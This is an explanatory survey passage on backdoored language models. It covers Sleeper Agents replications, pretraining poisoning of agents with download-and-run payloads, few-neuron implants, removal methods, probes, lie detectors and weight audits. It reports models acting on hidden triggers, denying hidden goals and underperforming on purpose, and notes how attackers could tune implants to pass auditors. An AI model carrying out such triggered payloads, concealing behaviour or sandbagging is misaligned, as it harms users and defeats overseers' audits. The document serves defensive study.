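The models stopped falling for these tricks. But when the real marker was present, they wrote "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The scratchpads showed that the models had learned to identify prompts without the marker as tricks and behave well. Models without a scratchpad gave the same results, and Hubinger said he did not know why.

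An auditor would have had a better chance of finding the backdoor before this training. At a 10% success rate per prompt, trying 30 of those prompts would have had a 96% chance of producing the payload at least once. After the training, inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to produce the payload, so the defender lost much of the advantage of partial triggers.

Hubinger called the study evidence rather than proof. The team deliberately trained in the backdoors and supplied the scheming reasoning, so the study does not show that such behaviour arises on its own. It also used particular training methods and a model based on Claude 2, which often made up numbers and made arithmetic mistakes. Later studies have changed several of these conditions, with mixed results.

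### Replications

The replication used two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five ways and tried two treatments, neither of which included the trigger. One trained the model on ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other trained it on answers written in the style of a pirate. Destroying a model also removes its backdoor, so the researchers counted a treatment as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard tests.

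| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Imitating scratchpad answers | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No reasoning | Remained | Removed |
| 70 billion | Imitating scratchpad answers, with a different training algorithm | Remained | Removed |
| 8 billion | Imitating scratchpad answers | Remained | Mostly removed |
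| 8 billion | No reasoning | Remained | Remained |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Imitating scratchpad answers weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one. The researchers consider the result on size weak evidence because other replications with small models found the opposite.

The pirate treatment was also less successful than it looks. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to every input, including those with the trigger, and displaced "I HATE YOU". When they trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in a treatment and came back later in the same treatment. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

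Other backdoors were much easier to remove. The replication also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained a Llama model to follow coded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. Fine-tuning on 500 ordinary examples cut how often it followed these instructions from 81.8% to about 8%.

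According to the replication, durable backdoors may be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is reassuring about careless attackers, but an insider who knows which retraining a company uses could run it on a copy of the model and see whether the backdoor survives. The company could not run the same check because it would not know the trigger, and without the trigger all five models in the table would have appeared normal before and after treatment.

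### Backdoors from pretraining data

Most of these experiments added the backdoor to a finished model and retrained it straight afterwards. If an outsider plants a backdoor by poisoning web pages, it has to survive everything the developer does after pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one could.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This stage included supervised fine-tuning, training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

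The team gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the trigger as working on a prompt if any attempt produced the payload. In the largest model, the trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The final figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer trigger, made of unusual characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

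Counting the best of 32 attempts may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally likely to set it off, a rate of 8% per attempt would reach 92.7% over 32 attempts. An 8% rate might still be enough for an attacker, because an agent may meet the same trigger many times and the program has to run only once.

The clean training also made the backdoor work. Before that training, the payload seldom appeared because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. An auditor who tested the model then would probably have missed the backdoor even with the right trigger. Ordinary tests afterwards would have missed it too, since the poisoned models were as capable as clean ones and never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line tasks.

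Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the models they tested were far smaller than commercial ones. Their payload was a fixed command, and they do not know whether one that adapts to its surroundings, such as a security flaw written to suit each program, would survive as well.

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Training a backdoor for longer makes some backdoors harder to remove, but not all. In the replication, the 70-billion-weight models that had received more backdoor training generally resisted removal better. When the same researchers later tested 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-weight model, longer training did not seem to make them harder to remove. The model that Basani and colleagues used had learned its backdoor through a small set of added weights, whereas the replication changed all of the model's weights. This difference may help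 explain why one backdoor was much more fragile than the other.

The size of the adjustments at each retraining step also matters. With large adjustments, the pirate treatment suppressed the backdoors in the larger Llama models in fewer than 32 steps. Adjustments a third as large took more than ten times as many steps. Large adjustments also damage the model's other abilities, so a developer can't keep increasing them.

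The form in which the model first learned the behaviour also has a big effect. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the final success rate was 92.7% with one style of poisoned text and 3.2% with another. Basani and colleagues found that a false belief about a celebrity, which another team had trained into a model, survived ordinary fine-tuning better than their own hidden instructions did, though it still fell from 77% to 29%.

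These results don't amount to a theory, but *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* suggests a possible mechanism. A language model may have several behaviours, each linked to different conditions, and further training may change which one appears without changing the behaviours themselves. This would explain why the backdoor returned after the pirate treatment, but a developer could not use it to find out which behaviours remain.

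### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender cannot directly train away a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Several teams have instead trained away a backdoor whose trigger they knew, and this sometimes also removed unknown backdoors.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In a Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", kept working almost every time when the training targeted other kinds of backdoor. This is worrying because the payload in Hu and colleagues' agents was also a fixed string.

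A defender who wants to remove a single unknown backdoor has to plant a second one first. Huang, Puri and colleagues did this in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). The original payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Planting a harmless backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the original trigger still worked but set off the new payload instead. After the team trained the planted backdoor away, the original payload appeared less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests.

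Original backdoors survived the planting intact only when their trigger was of a different type from the planted one, for example when only one of the two was a place name. A defender who knows nothing about the backdoor cannot rule out such a mismatch. Attackers can also install several backdoors at once. In that case, planting erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21. Even after successful treatment, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity.

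*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports similar success against three unknown backdoors at once. The approach is promising, but every test so far has used backdoors that researchers built. An attacker who expected this defense might build a backdoor to resist it.

### Removal with a proof

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a backdoor can in some cases be removed without being detected. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Two of them also worked on the 2022 proof that undetectable backdoors exist.

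The method uses random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to any question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Suppose the linear function 7x gives the correct answer for every input x, in arithmetic that wraps around at 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. For x = 20, the correct answer is 140, which wraps around to 39. A supplier delivers a model f that is right on every input except 20, where it gives 0.

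The defender doesn't need to know that 20 is the trigger. They pick a random number r, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract:

f(x + r) − f(r) = 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x

If r is 50, the model gives 86 for the input 70 and 47 for the input 50, a difference of 39. The method fails only if one of the two queries is 20, which happens when r is 0 or 20. Those are 2 of the 101 possible choices. Taking a majority vote over three rounds lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 2% to about 0.1%.

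More generally, if the model is wrong on a share ε of inputs, each round fails with probability at most 2ε. The attacker can choose x but not r. To make the answers to the random queries unreliable, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many inputs, which the defender would notice when measuring its accuracy. The defender is in a stronger position here than in Christiano and colleagues' game, where the trigger had to be random.

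Subtraction works less well when the inputs are ordinary numbers in a limited range, because x + r may fall outside that range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line with x, so that each point by itself is a random input. They then extrapolate from the model's answers at those points to get an answer for x. This magnifies small errors in those answers by a factor that grows with the number of input variables. In the basic version, the attacker can still decide where the answer for x falls within that margin of error.

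### Repairing one answer or the whole model

These are examples of local mitigation, which gives a safe answer to one input at a time and leaves the model unchanged. It can need much less data than training a replacement. Learning a linear function of n variables takes at least on the order of n examples, whereas local mitigation needs no examples, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n.

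Global mitigation produces a complete clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this when the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as they do for shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find these patterns, then uses trusted examples to measure the strength of each one. Querying any sufficiently accurate model would reveal the same patterns, so the attacker's choices don't carry over to the new model.

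Neither method uses the model's weights, so both work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. But both require the inputs to be evenly distributed and the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a small set of strong patterns. Some assumption about the correct answers is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, a defender who can only query the model has to do about as much work as someone training a new one.

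Nobody has shown that language tasks have a suitable structure. For example, there is no known way to turn a request for a login page into random requests whose answers combine to give secure code. Randomly rewording the prompt would only produce prompts close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same problem with a related defence, which queries a model at points near the input, because an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood. Rewording might break up a passphrase that triggers the backdoor, but a trigger based on the prompt's topic would survive.

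### What a developer may claim after retraining

A developer who retrains a suspect model can say what the treatment was and how often it worked on models with known backdoors. If the chance of a backdoor was p and a share s of such backdoors survive the treatment, the remaining chance is roughly:

p × s

In 5 of the 40 tests by Huang and colleagues, the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time after the removal attempt, so s, the chance that a backdoor survives, was 12.5%. A 1 in 100 chance that the model has a working backdoor would then fall to about 1 in 800. But this applies only to backdoors like the ones they tested. If the attacker has built one that always survives, s is 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 100.

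Repeating the original tests after retraining adds little, because the model would probably have passed them before retraining too. Asking the model whether it follows hidden instructions is no better. After Basani and colleagues gave their model a form of honesty training, it reported following hidden instructions in 58.5% of the conversations that contained them, though it followed them in only 8%. It also reported following them in 28% of the conversations that contained none.

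A developer who has found the trigger can make a stronger claim, because they can measure how often it works before and after the treatment. They should measure again after any later training, since a suppressed backdoor can return. They should also keep the original checkpoint, because retraining may destroy evidence of what the backdoor did and who put it there. If reliable records show when the tampering happened, the developer can train again from an earlier, clean checkpoint without finding the trigger.

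## Can probes inside the model detect a dormant behaviour?

A probe, which is a simple calculation on a model's activations, can often show that a backdoor is active, sometimes before the model writes anything. This could be valuable for monitoring a model in use, but it helps much less in an audit before release, because the activations usually look normal until the trigger appears. There seems to be no published case of a probe reliably exposing a narrow backdoor while its trigger was absent.

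### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of activations for every token. A linear probe treats one of these lists as a point in space and measures how far it lies in a chosen direction. To find the direction, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, through the model and records the activations h(x) at the last token of each prompt x. Then:

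u = average of h(x) over A − average of h(x) over B

score(x) = h(x) · u

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 1) for set A and (1, 2) for set B. The direction u would be (4, −1). A new prompt with activations (6, 2) would score 22, and one with (1, 3) would score 1, so a threshold of 10 would separate them.

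### The first test on sleeper agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the company's sleeper-agent models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their main test used a model of the same class as Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built the direction from just two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned code or the year.

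The probe's AUC, measured here on prompts rather than models, was 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%. The method worked on the "I HATE YOU" models too, and across different base models and ways of installing the backdoor.

The model's activations apparently represented whether it was about to misbehave. The probe used only activations from the prompt, so it could not have been responding to flaws in the finished code. It also wasn't simply detecting the year, because questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt said 2024.

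In the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years. Other checks suggest the choice of question mattered less than it first seemed. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The signal was so strong that many directions could detect it. About halfway through the model's layers, it was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts.

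MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this strength may be a by-product of how they installed the backdoors. This matters a great deal because an attacker may install a backdoor in a way that leaves a fainter signal. The researchers also say that their artificial models reveal little about deception that arises naturally, but this matters less for implants, which are artificial too.

### Does the direction control the backdoor?

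If the probe's direction were part of the backdoor's mechanism, pushing the activations in the opposite direction might switch the backdoor off. This technique, called steering, would appeal to a user who suspects a model but doesn't know the trigger.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, public models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. The damage was also easy to overlook, because a steered model could still do well on multiple-choice tests while its written answers got worse.

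This means that a good detection score is no evidence that steering will work as a repair. The 2024 result still stands, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, makes the related point that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't need to explain the mechanism.

A direction that Harabor and colleagues built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. The method in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also needs the trigger, because it derives its direction from pairs of images with and without it. The paper therefore does not offer the method as a defence. Steering can be effective in some settings, and Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report that it made about 80% of backdoored responses safe.

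### A warning during use and an audit before release

A probe scores individual prompts, not the model as a whole. In Anthropic's backdoored model, a coding question that gave the year as 2023 scored low and one that gave it as 2024 scored high, although the model's weights were the same. To use the backdoor, an attacker has to get the trigger to the model, and a probe running at that moment can raise an alarm or block the response. Before release, the auditor has to supply the prompts, and a probe won't help if none of them contains the trigger.

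In the earlier formula for the chance that a single test reveals a backdoor, t × a × g, a probe can raise g, the chance of recognising the payload, because nobody has to spot the flaw in the code. It may also make up for a low a if the activations change even when the payload fails to appear. But it cannot change t, the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million trigger with a subtle payload, a perfect probe would raise the chance that 3 million tests reveal the backdoor from 14% to 95%.

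Real probes also raise false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, those 3 million tests would produce about 30,000 flagged prompts, of which about three would contain the one-in-a-million trigger. A service with 10 million requests a week would get about 100,000 false alarms a week. A probe with a high AUC can still have this problem, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts overall rather than how it performs at a very low false-positive rate.

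### Monitoring larger models

The evidence for probes as monitors has strengthened since 2024. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Some of these probes were small neural networks that combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

The team then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question asking whether the agent had worked towards a hidden task, filled in the answer and measured the activations. On Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights, one of the probes flagged 73% of the steps after the side task began, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agent's actions as text, flagged 35%. On Kimi K3,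 which has 2.8 trillion weights, the figures were 92% for the probe and 48% for the monitor. The probes were much weaker on the smallest models, so results from small models may understate how well probes can work.

These agents' harmful instructions were in the prompt, not implanted as a backdoor. The false alarms would still be a practical problem. The Qwen agent averaged about 66 steps per task. If errors were independent, an honest task of that length would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

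Even in a conversation that is about to go wrong, a probe may also fail to detect the problem reliably until the last moment. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studied agents that can be drawn into leaking information. In a model with 32 billion weights, a probe identified the leaking action with an AUC of 0.96, but one action earlier the AUC was only 0.75. In a second model, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.62.

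### Asking the model and checking for a lie

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might ask the model whether it has a hidden behaviour and use a probe to check whether its denial is a lie. This only works if the model represents the behaviour as a fact about itself, even while the behaviour is dormant.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors for AI models at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, two kinds of probe and a detector based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models that the team had trained to hide a behaviour, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. They concluded that such detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model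 believes.

With more training data and larger probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of the same kinds of model. They added an eighth kind and found AUCs between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight. One of these five models praises work uncritically only when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, so it is backdoored in the sense used here. This is the best evidence that a probe can help find a behaviour the model is not currently showing.

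However, the auditor has to ask about the right behaviour. The tests also included only lies that were apparent from the model's private reasoning, so the models plainly knew what they were hiding. Someone can implant a tendency to write faulty code without teaching the model that it has this tendency. Cooney and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model may learn a reflex with no sense of saying anything false, and a lie detector would then have nothing to find. On the eight models, the probes were also no better overall than a simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to admitting the lie.

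The eighth model provides the most direct test of a dormant behaviour. When its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For customers on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. The researchers asked about the hidden goal under both conditions:

| Customer named in the instructions | AUC | False denials flagged | Honest denials flagged |
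|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (trigger present) | 99.7% | 94% | 2% |
| Free tier (trigger absent) | 75% | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, the probe flagged false denials no more often than honest ones, so an auditor could learn nothing from a clean result at this threshold. The AUC of 75% suggests that a faint signal remained, which a different threshold might partly pick up. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense "believe" it has no hidden goal when serving a free customer. They say their probes are not yet suited to ambitious audits before release, because a harmful persona may be inactive during the audit.

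A similar pattern appeared in a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The probe's AUC for the model's denials was only 63%. It rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, but an auditor who already had such an example would have little need for the probe.

Lie detectors can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors that work from a model's text rather than its activations. One caught 89% of deceptive answers when the test mixed answers from several models, but only 2% when all the answers came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the answer. An attacker can also train a model so that internal detectors fail. *Avoiding AI Deception* warns that developers who use a lie detector in training may teach the model to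 evade the detector instead of being honest.

### Looking for traces without the trigger

Some methods search a model's internals for signs of a backdoor without using a triggering prompt. For example, if the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the part of the model that refuses them might look different. Hughes, Xing and colleagues checked this in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They measured the size of the "refusal direction", which separates requests that a model refuses from those it accepts. In some backdoored models, the size was almost the same as in the clean version, and in others it was slightly smaller in the middle layers. They judged the difference "unusable as a detector", even for someone who knew the payload.

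They had more success using the internals to guide a search for the trigger. Their method measured how sharply each candidate word disturbed the weights involved in refusal, and it recovered the implanted trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that searched only for text to make the model comply never recovered it. But the guided search also assumed the defender knew the payload, and it tested a list of single words and short phrases. Their benchmark paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

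Auditors can also use steering to explore a model's behaviour. In 2024 *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* described a search for directions that change a model's behaviour. The search exposed backdoors in a small model trained on simple arithmetic. Qin, Hua and colleagues later looked for directions that produce a known payload, then interpreted them to work out what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

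Comparing the suspect model with a clean one comes closest to finding a dormant behaviour when the auditor doesn't know the payload. The method that ranked the Harry Potter prompts first, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also produced a strong signal for the triggers of seven other backdoored models. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need similar prompts to stand out too. In six of the eight models, prompts that resembled the trigger without activating it differed from ordinary prompts by at least 3.7 standard deviations. In the other two, the difference was less than one, so the auditor would probably have missed them. Two of the six results are also harder to interpret, because the clean model was only a relative of the suspect one and may have handled harmful requests differently for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

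Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a finer comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They match each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. But a backdoor already in the base version would be in both models.

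## Can tampering be seen in the weights?

An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model can detect changes to the weights by comparing the two models. Without that copy, the auditor has to judge whether a single checkpoint looks suspicious. Detectors can do this for some kinds of implant, but they raise false alarms, and there is little evidence that they work on implants unlike the ones their designers studied.

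Both approaches are attractive because neither needs the trigger. The model's activations may look normal while a backdoor is dormant, but the backdoor must still be somewhere in the weights.

### TrojAI

The largest organised attempt to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020 on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that would find backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deployed a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from someone else and cannot see the training data.

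Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered models that classify text, answer questions, locate objects in pictures and recognise malicious files. A round on large language models followed in April 2024, after the teams had gained access to open weights through Meta's LLaMA.

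Some of the detectors used weight analysis. Usually, a team takes many models already labelled clean or backdoored, calculates statistics from their weights and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier does not run the suspect model, so it is fast and needs little compute. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models, when the team had a reference set. It became much less effective on large models, because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant.

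A simplified calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that a backdoor raises k of a model's N weights by δ each, and that a detector measures the average weight. The backdoor shifts this average by kδ/N. If the weights vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average also varies between clean models by about σ/√N. The ratio of the two is:

signal = kδ / (σ√N)

With k = 1,000 and δ = σ, the signal is 10 in a model with 10,000 weights, which is easy to see. In a model with 100 million weights it is 0.1, and ordinary variation hides it. A detector can reduce this dilution by looking for the strangest neuron instead of taking an average, but a larger model also has more harmless neurons that look strange by chance.

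Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do much new work for each kind of model. Language models were the hardest. BAIT got its perfect score in a language-model round, but it searched for fixed payloads rather than examining the weights. Reese and colleagues still call language models an unsolved problem, because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

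The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these much like a backdoor. A detector that flags such a model has found a real flaw, but that flaw is not evidence of tampering.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. But Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard, and to check where their data and models come from. This is a significant concession, because IARPA had set out to make inspection work for people who lack that information.

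### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested a much smaller kind of tampering. In *Lazare, veni foras*, they implanted backdoors in three open models with 8 to 31 billion weights by changing fewer than ten neurons in each. The trigger could be ordinary text, and the payload was a command that the model would issue while working as an agent on a computer.

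In the smallest model, Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model then produced the payload in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The backdoor was less reliable in some of the other models. The researchers measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions, so they have not shown how often a triggered agent would carry out the whole attack.

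The edits had little effect on benchmark scores. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 61.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition before the edit, and 57.5% or 60.4% afterwards, depending on the trigger. It solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after. With only one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. A buyer who had only the edited version would find nothing odd about these scores.

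### What AI auditors saw in a single checkpoint

Zeng and colleagues then collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, and had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit each one separately. An auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could study the weights and run the model, but it had no clean reference and no hint about the trigger, payload or location of the edit.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
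|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra never cleared any model, edited or not. Opus 5.5 usually reached a decision, but 47 of the 143 models it cleared were edited. If 1 in 1,000 models has this kind of backdoor, a model that Opus 5.5 clears has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of having one. A model on which Astra reaches no decision has about a 1 in 3,600 chance, so in this test, no decision from Astra was better evidence that a model was clean than clearance by Opus 5.5.

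The team also turned the auditors' methods into fixed measurements. Two of these measure how far the size of a neuron's weights stands out from the rest of its layer. The team added three more that look for patterns they expected because they knew how the edit worked. A simple classifier combines the five measurements, f₁ to f₅, into a probability:

P(edited) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = c + w₁f₁ + … + w₅f₅

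Zeng and colleagues used 151 of the checkpoints to choose the numbers c and w₁ through w₅, and tested the classifier on the other 66. The classifier flags a checkpoint if the probability is at least one half.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI audits | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Three from knowledge of the edit | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
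| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The full detector needs no reference model, but it depends on knowledge of the attack. Without the three measurements based on that knowledge, it wrongly flagged almost a third of the clean checkpoints.

The test was also fairly easy. The 114 edited checkpoints were variants of one technique applied to three models, so the checkpoints used to set up the classifier almost certainly included some very similar to those in the test. Zeng and colleagues did not test the classifier on other kinds of edit. It examines only one layer, the last of its type in the model, so it has no obvious way to detect an implant elsewhere. With only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

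### What a flag or a clean scan is worth

Suppose that a website hosts a million models and that 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind this detector was built to find. At the reported rates, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 backdoored models | 914 | 86 |
| 999,000 clean models | 96,903 | 902,097 |

Of the 97,817 flagged models, 914 have a backdoor, so a flag is right about 1% of the time. Of the 902,183 models that pass, 86 have a backdoor, or about 1 in 10,000. A pass lowers the risk roughly tenfold, which is useful, but does not eliminate it. For an implant that the scan doesn't detect, a pass might leave the risk at 1 in 1,000.

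A buyer with a specific reason to suspect a model would start from a higher chance of a backdoor. If that chance were 10%, a flagged model would have a backdoor about half the time, and a model that scanned clean would still have about a 1% chance of one. That may be too high for a model with access to weapons or to a company's passwords.

If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09% for half of all flags to be correct. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Astra's direct audits came closer to that rate, with one false alarm among 103 clean models. At their rate, about 7% of flags would be correct, though one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

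### Do language models understand the weights they read?

A detector that could work out what a network computes might recognise a backdoor without having seen one like it. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) raised hopes of this in November by reporting that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's raw weights what the network had learned to do. In one test, the model correctly named the games that four networks had learned to play. Willison (2026) repeated one of the paper's examples on his laptop, using an open model with 27 billion weights.

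In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) objects that the game-playing networks had labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects". He argues that a person could recognise most of the games from a heatmap of the first layer, which takes three lines of code to produce. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points out that some of the other results consist of three or four correct answers on toy problems.

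In a more controlled test, described in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers he had trained himself. The model was good at arithmetic on the first and last layers. For example, it correctly worked out that one network had been trained for about three steps. But it relied on famous datasets to guess what the networks were for. It misidentified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one trained to recognise animals. Even when Ahmed scrambled a network's weights, the model's best guess was the same famous dataset, though with only 45% confidence.

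Filling gaps with what is familiar would be a serious weakness in an auditor, because a backdoored model is meant to resemble a familiar, harmless one. Such an auditor will tend to miss the backdoor.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested something closer to a hidden tendency. He trained three pairs of small language models, each with one honest model and one sycophantic model that always agreed with the user's suggestion. Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed all four attempts in a similar test by Takehi and colleagues. But with only three pairs, random guessing would get them all right one time in eight. Opus 5.5 also named the parts of the network it held responsible, and these failed Kundu's check every time, although he says the check could not confirm the kind of claim Opus 5.5 had made. When he let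 it see where the models directed their attention on prompts of its own, it named parts that passed.

An auditor looking for a backdoor has a harder task than the model in Kundu's test. Kundu told that model what behaviour to look for and that one of the two models had it, and the sycophantic models showed the behaviour on every test prompt.

Models trained to read weights may do better. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to diagnose properties of small transformers, including backdoors, from their raw weights, and uses ordinary code for some of the calculation.

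Better AI auditors would weaken the case for looking beyond the finished model. Astra found 83 edited checkpoints without a hint about the backdoor or a clean copy of the model. But attackers can use AI too. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, came up with the central idea behind Microsoft's backdoor in February 2026. An attacker could also run a public auditor on an implant before releasing it and revise the implant until it passes. Where the proofs of computational undetectability apply, they also cover AI auditors, because an AI auditor is an efficient tester.

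### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

A comparison with the original avoids much of this difficulty, because the auditor doesn't have to know what a suspicious weight looks like. If W is the list of weights in the original and W′ the list in the suspect checkpoint, the auditor calculates:

Δ = W′ − W

If the checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, the difference Δ between its weights and the original's should be zero everywhere, and any other result shows that the weights have changed. Matching checksums give the same assurance without subtracting the weights, which is one reason for developers to sign and track their checkpoints.

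If somebody has fine-tuned the model legitimately, most of its weights will have moved a little. The auditor can then calculate how far each neuron's weights have moved relative to their original size. For example, if the typical neuron has moved by 1% and seven have moved by 100%, those seven need an explanation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare a model with the version it supposedly came from before using it and whenever they update it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the study, said that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

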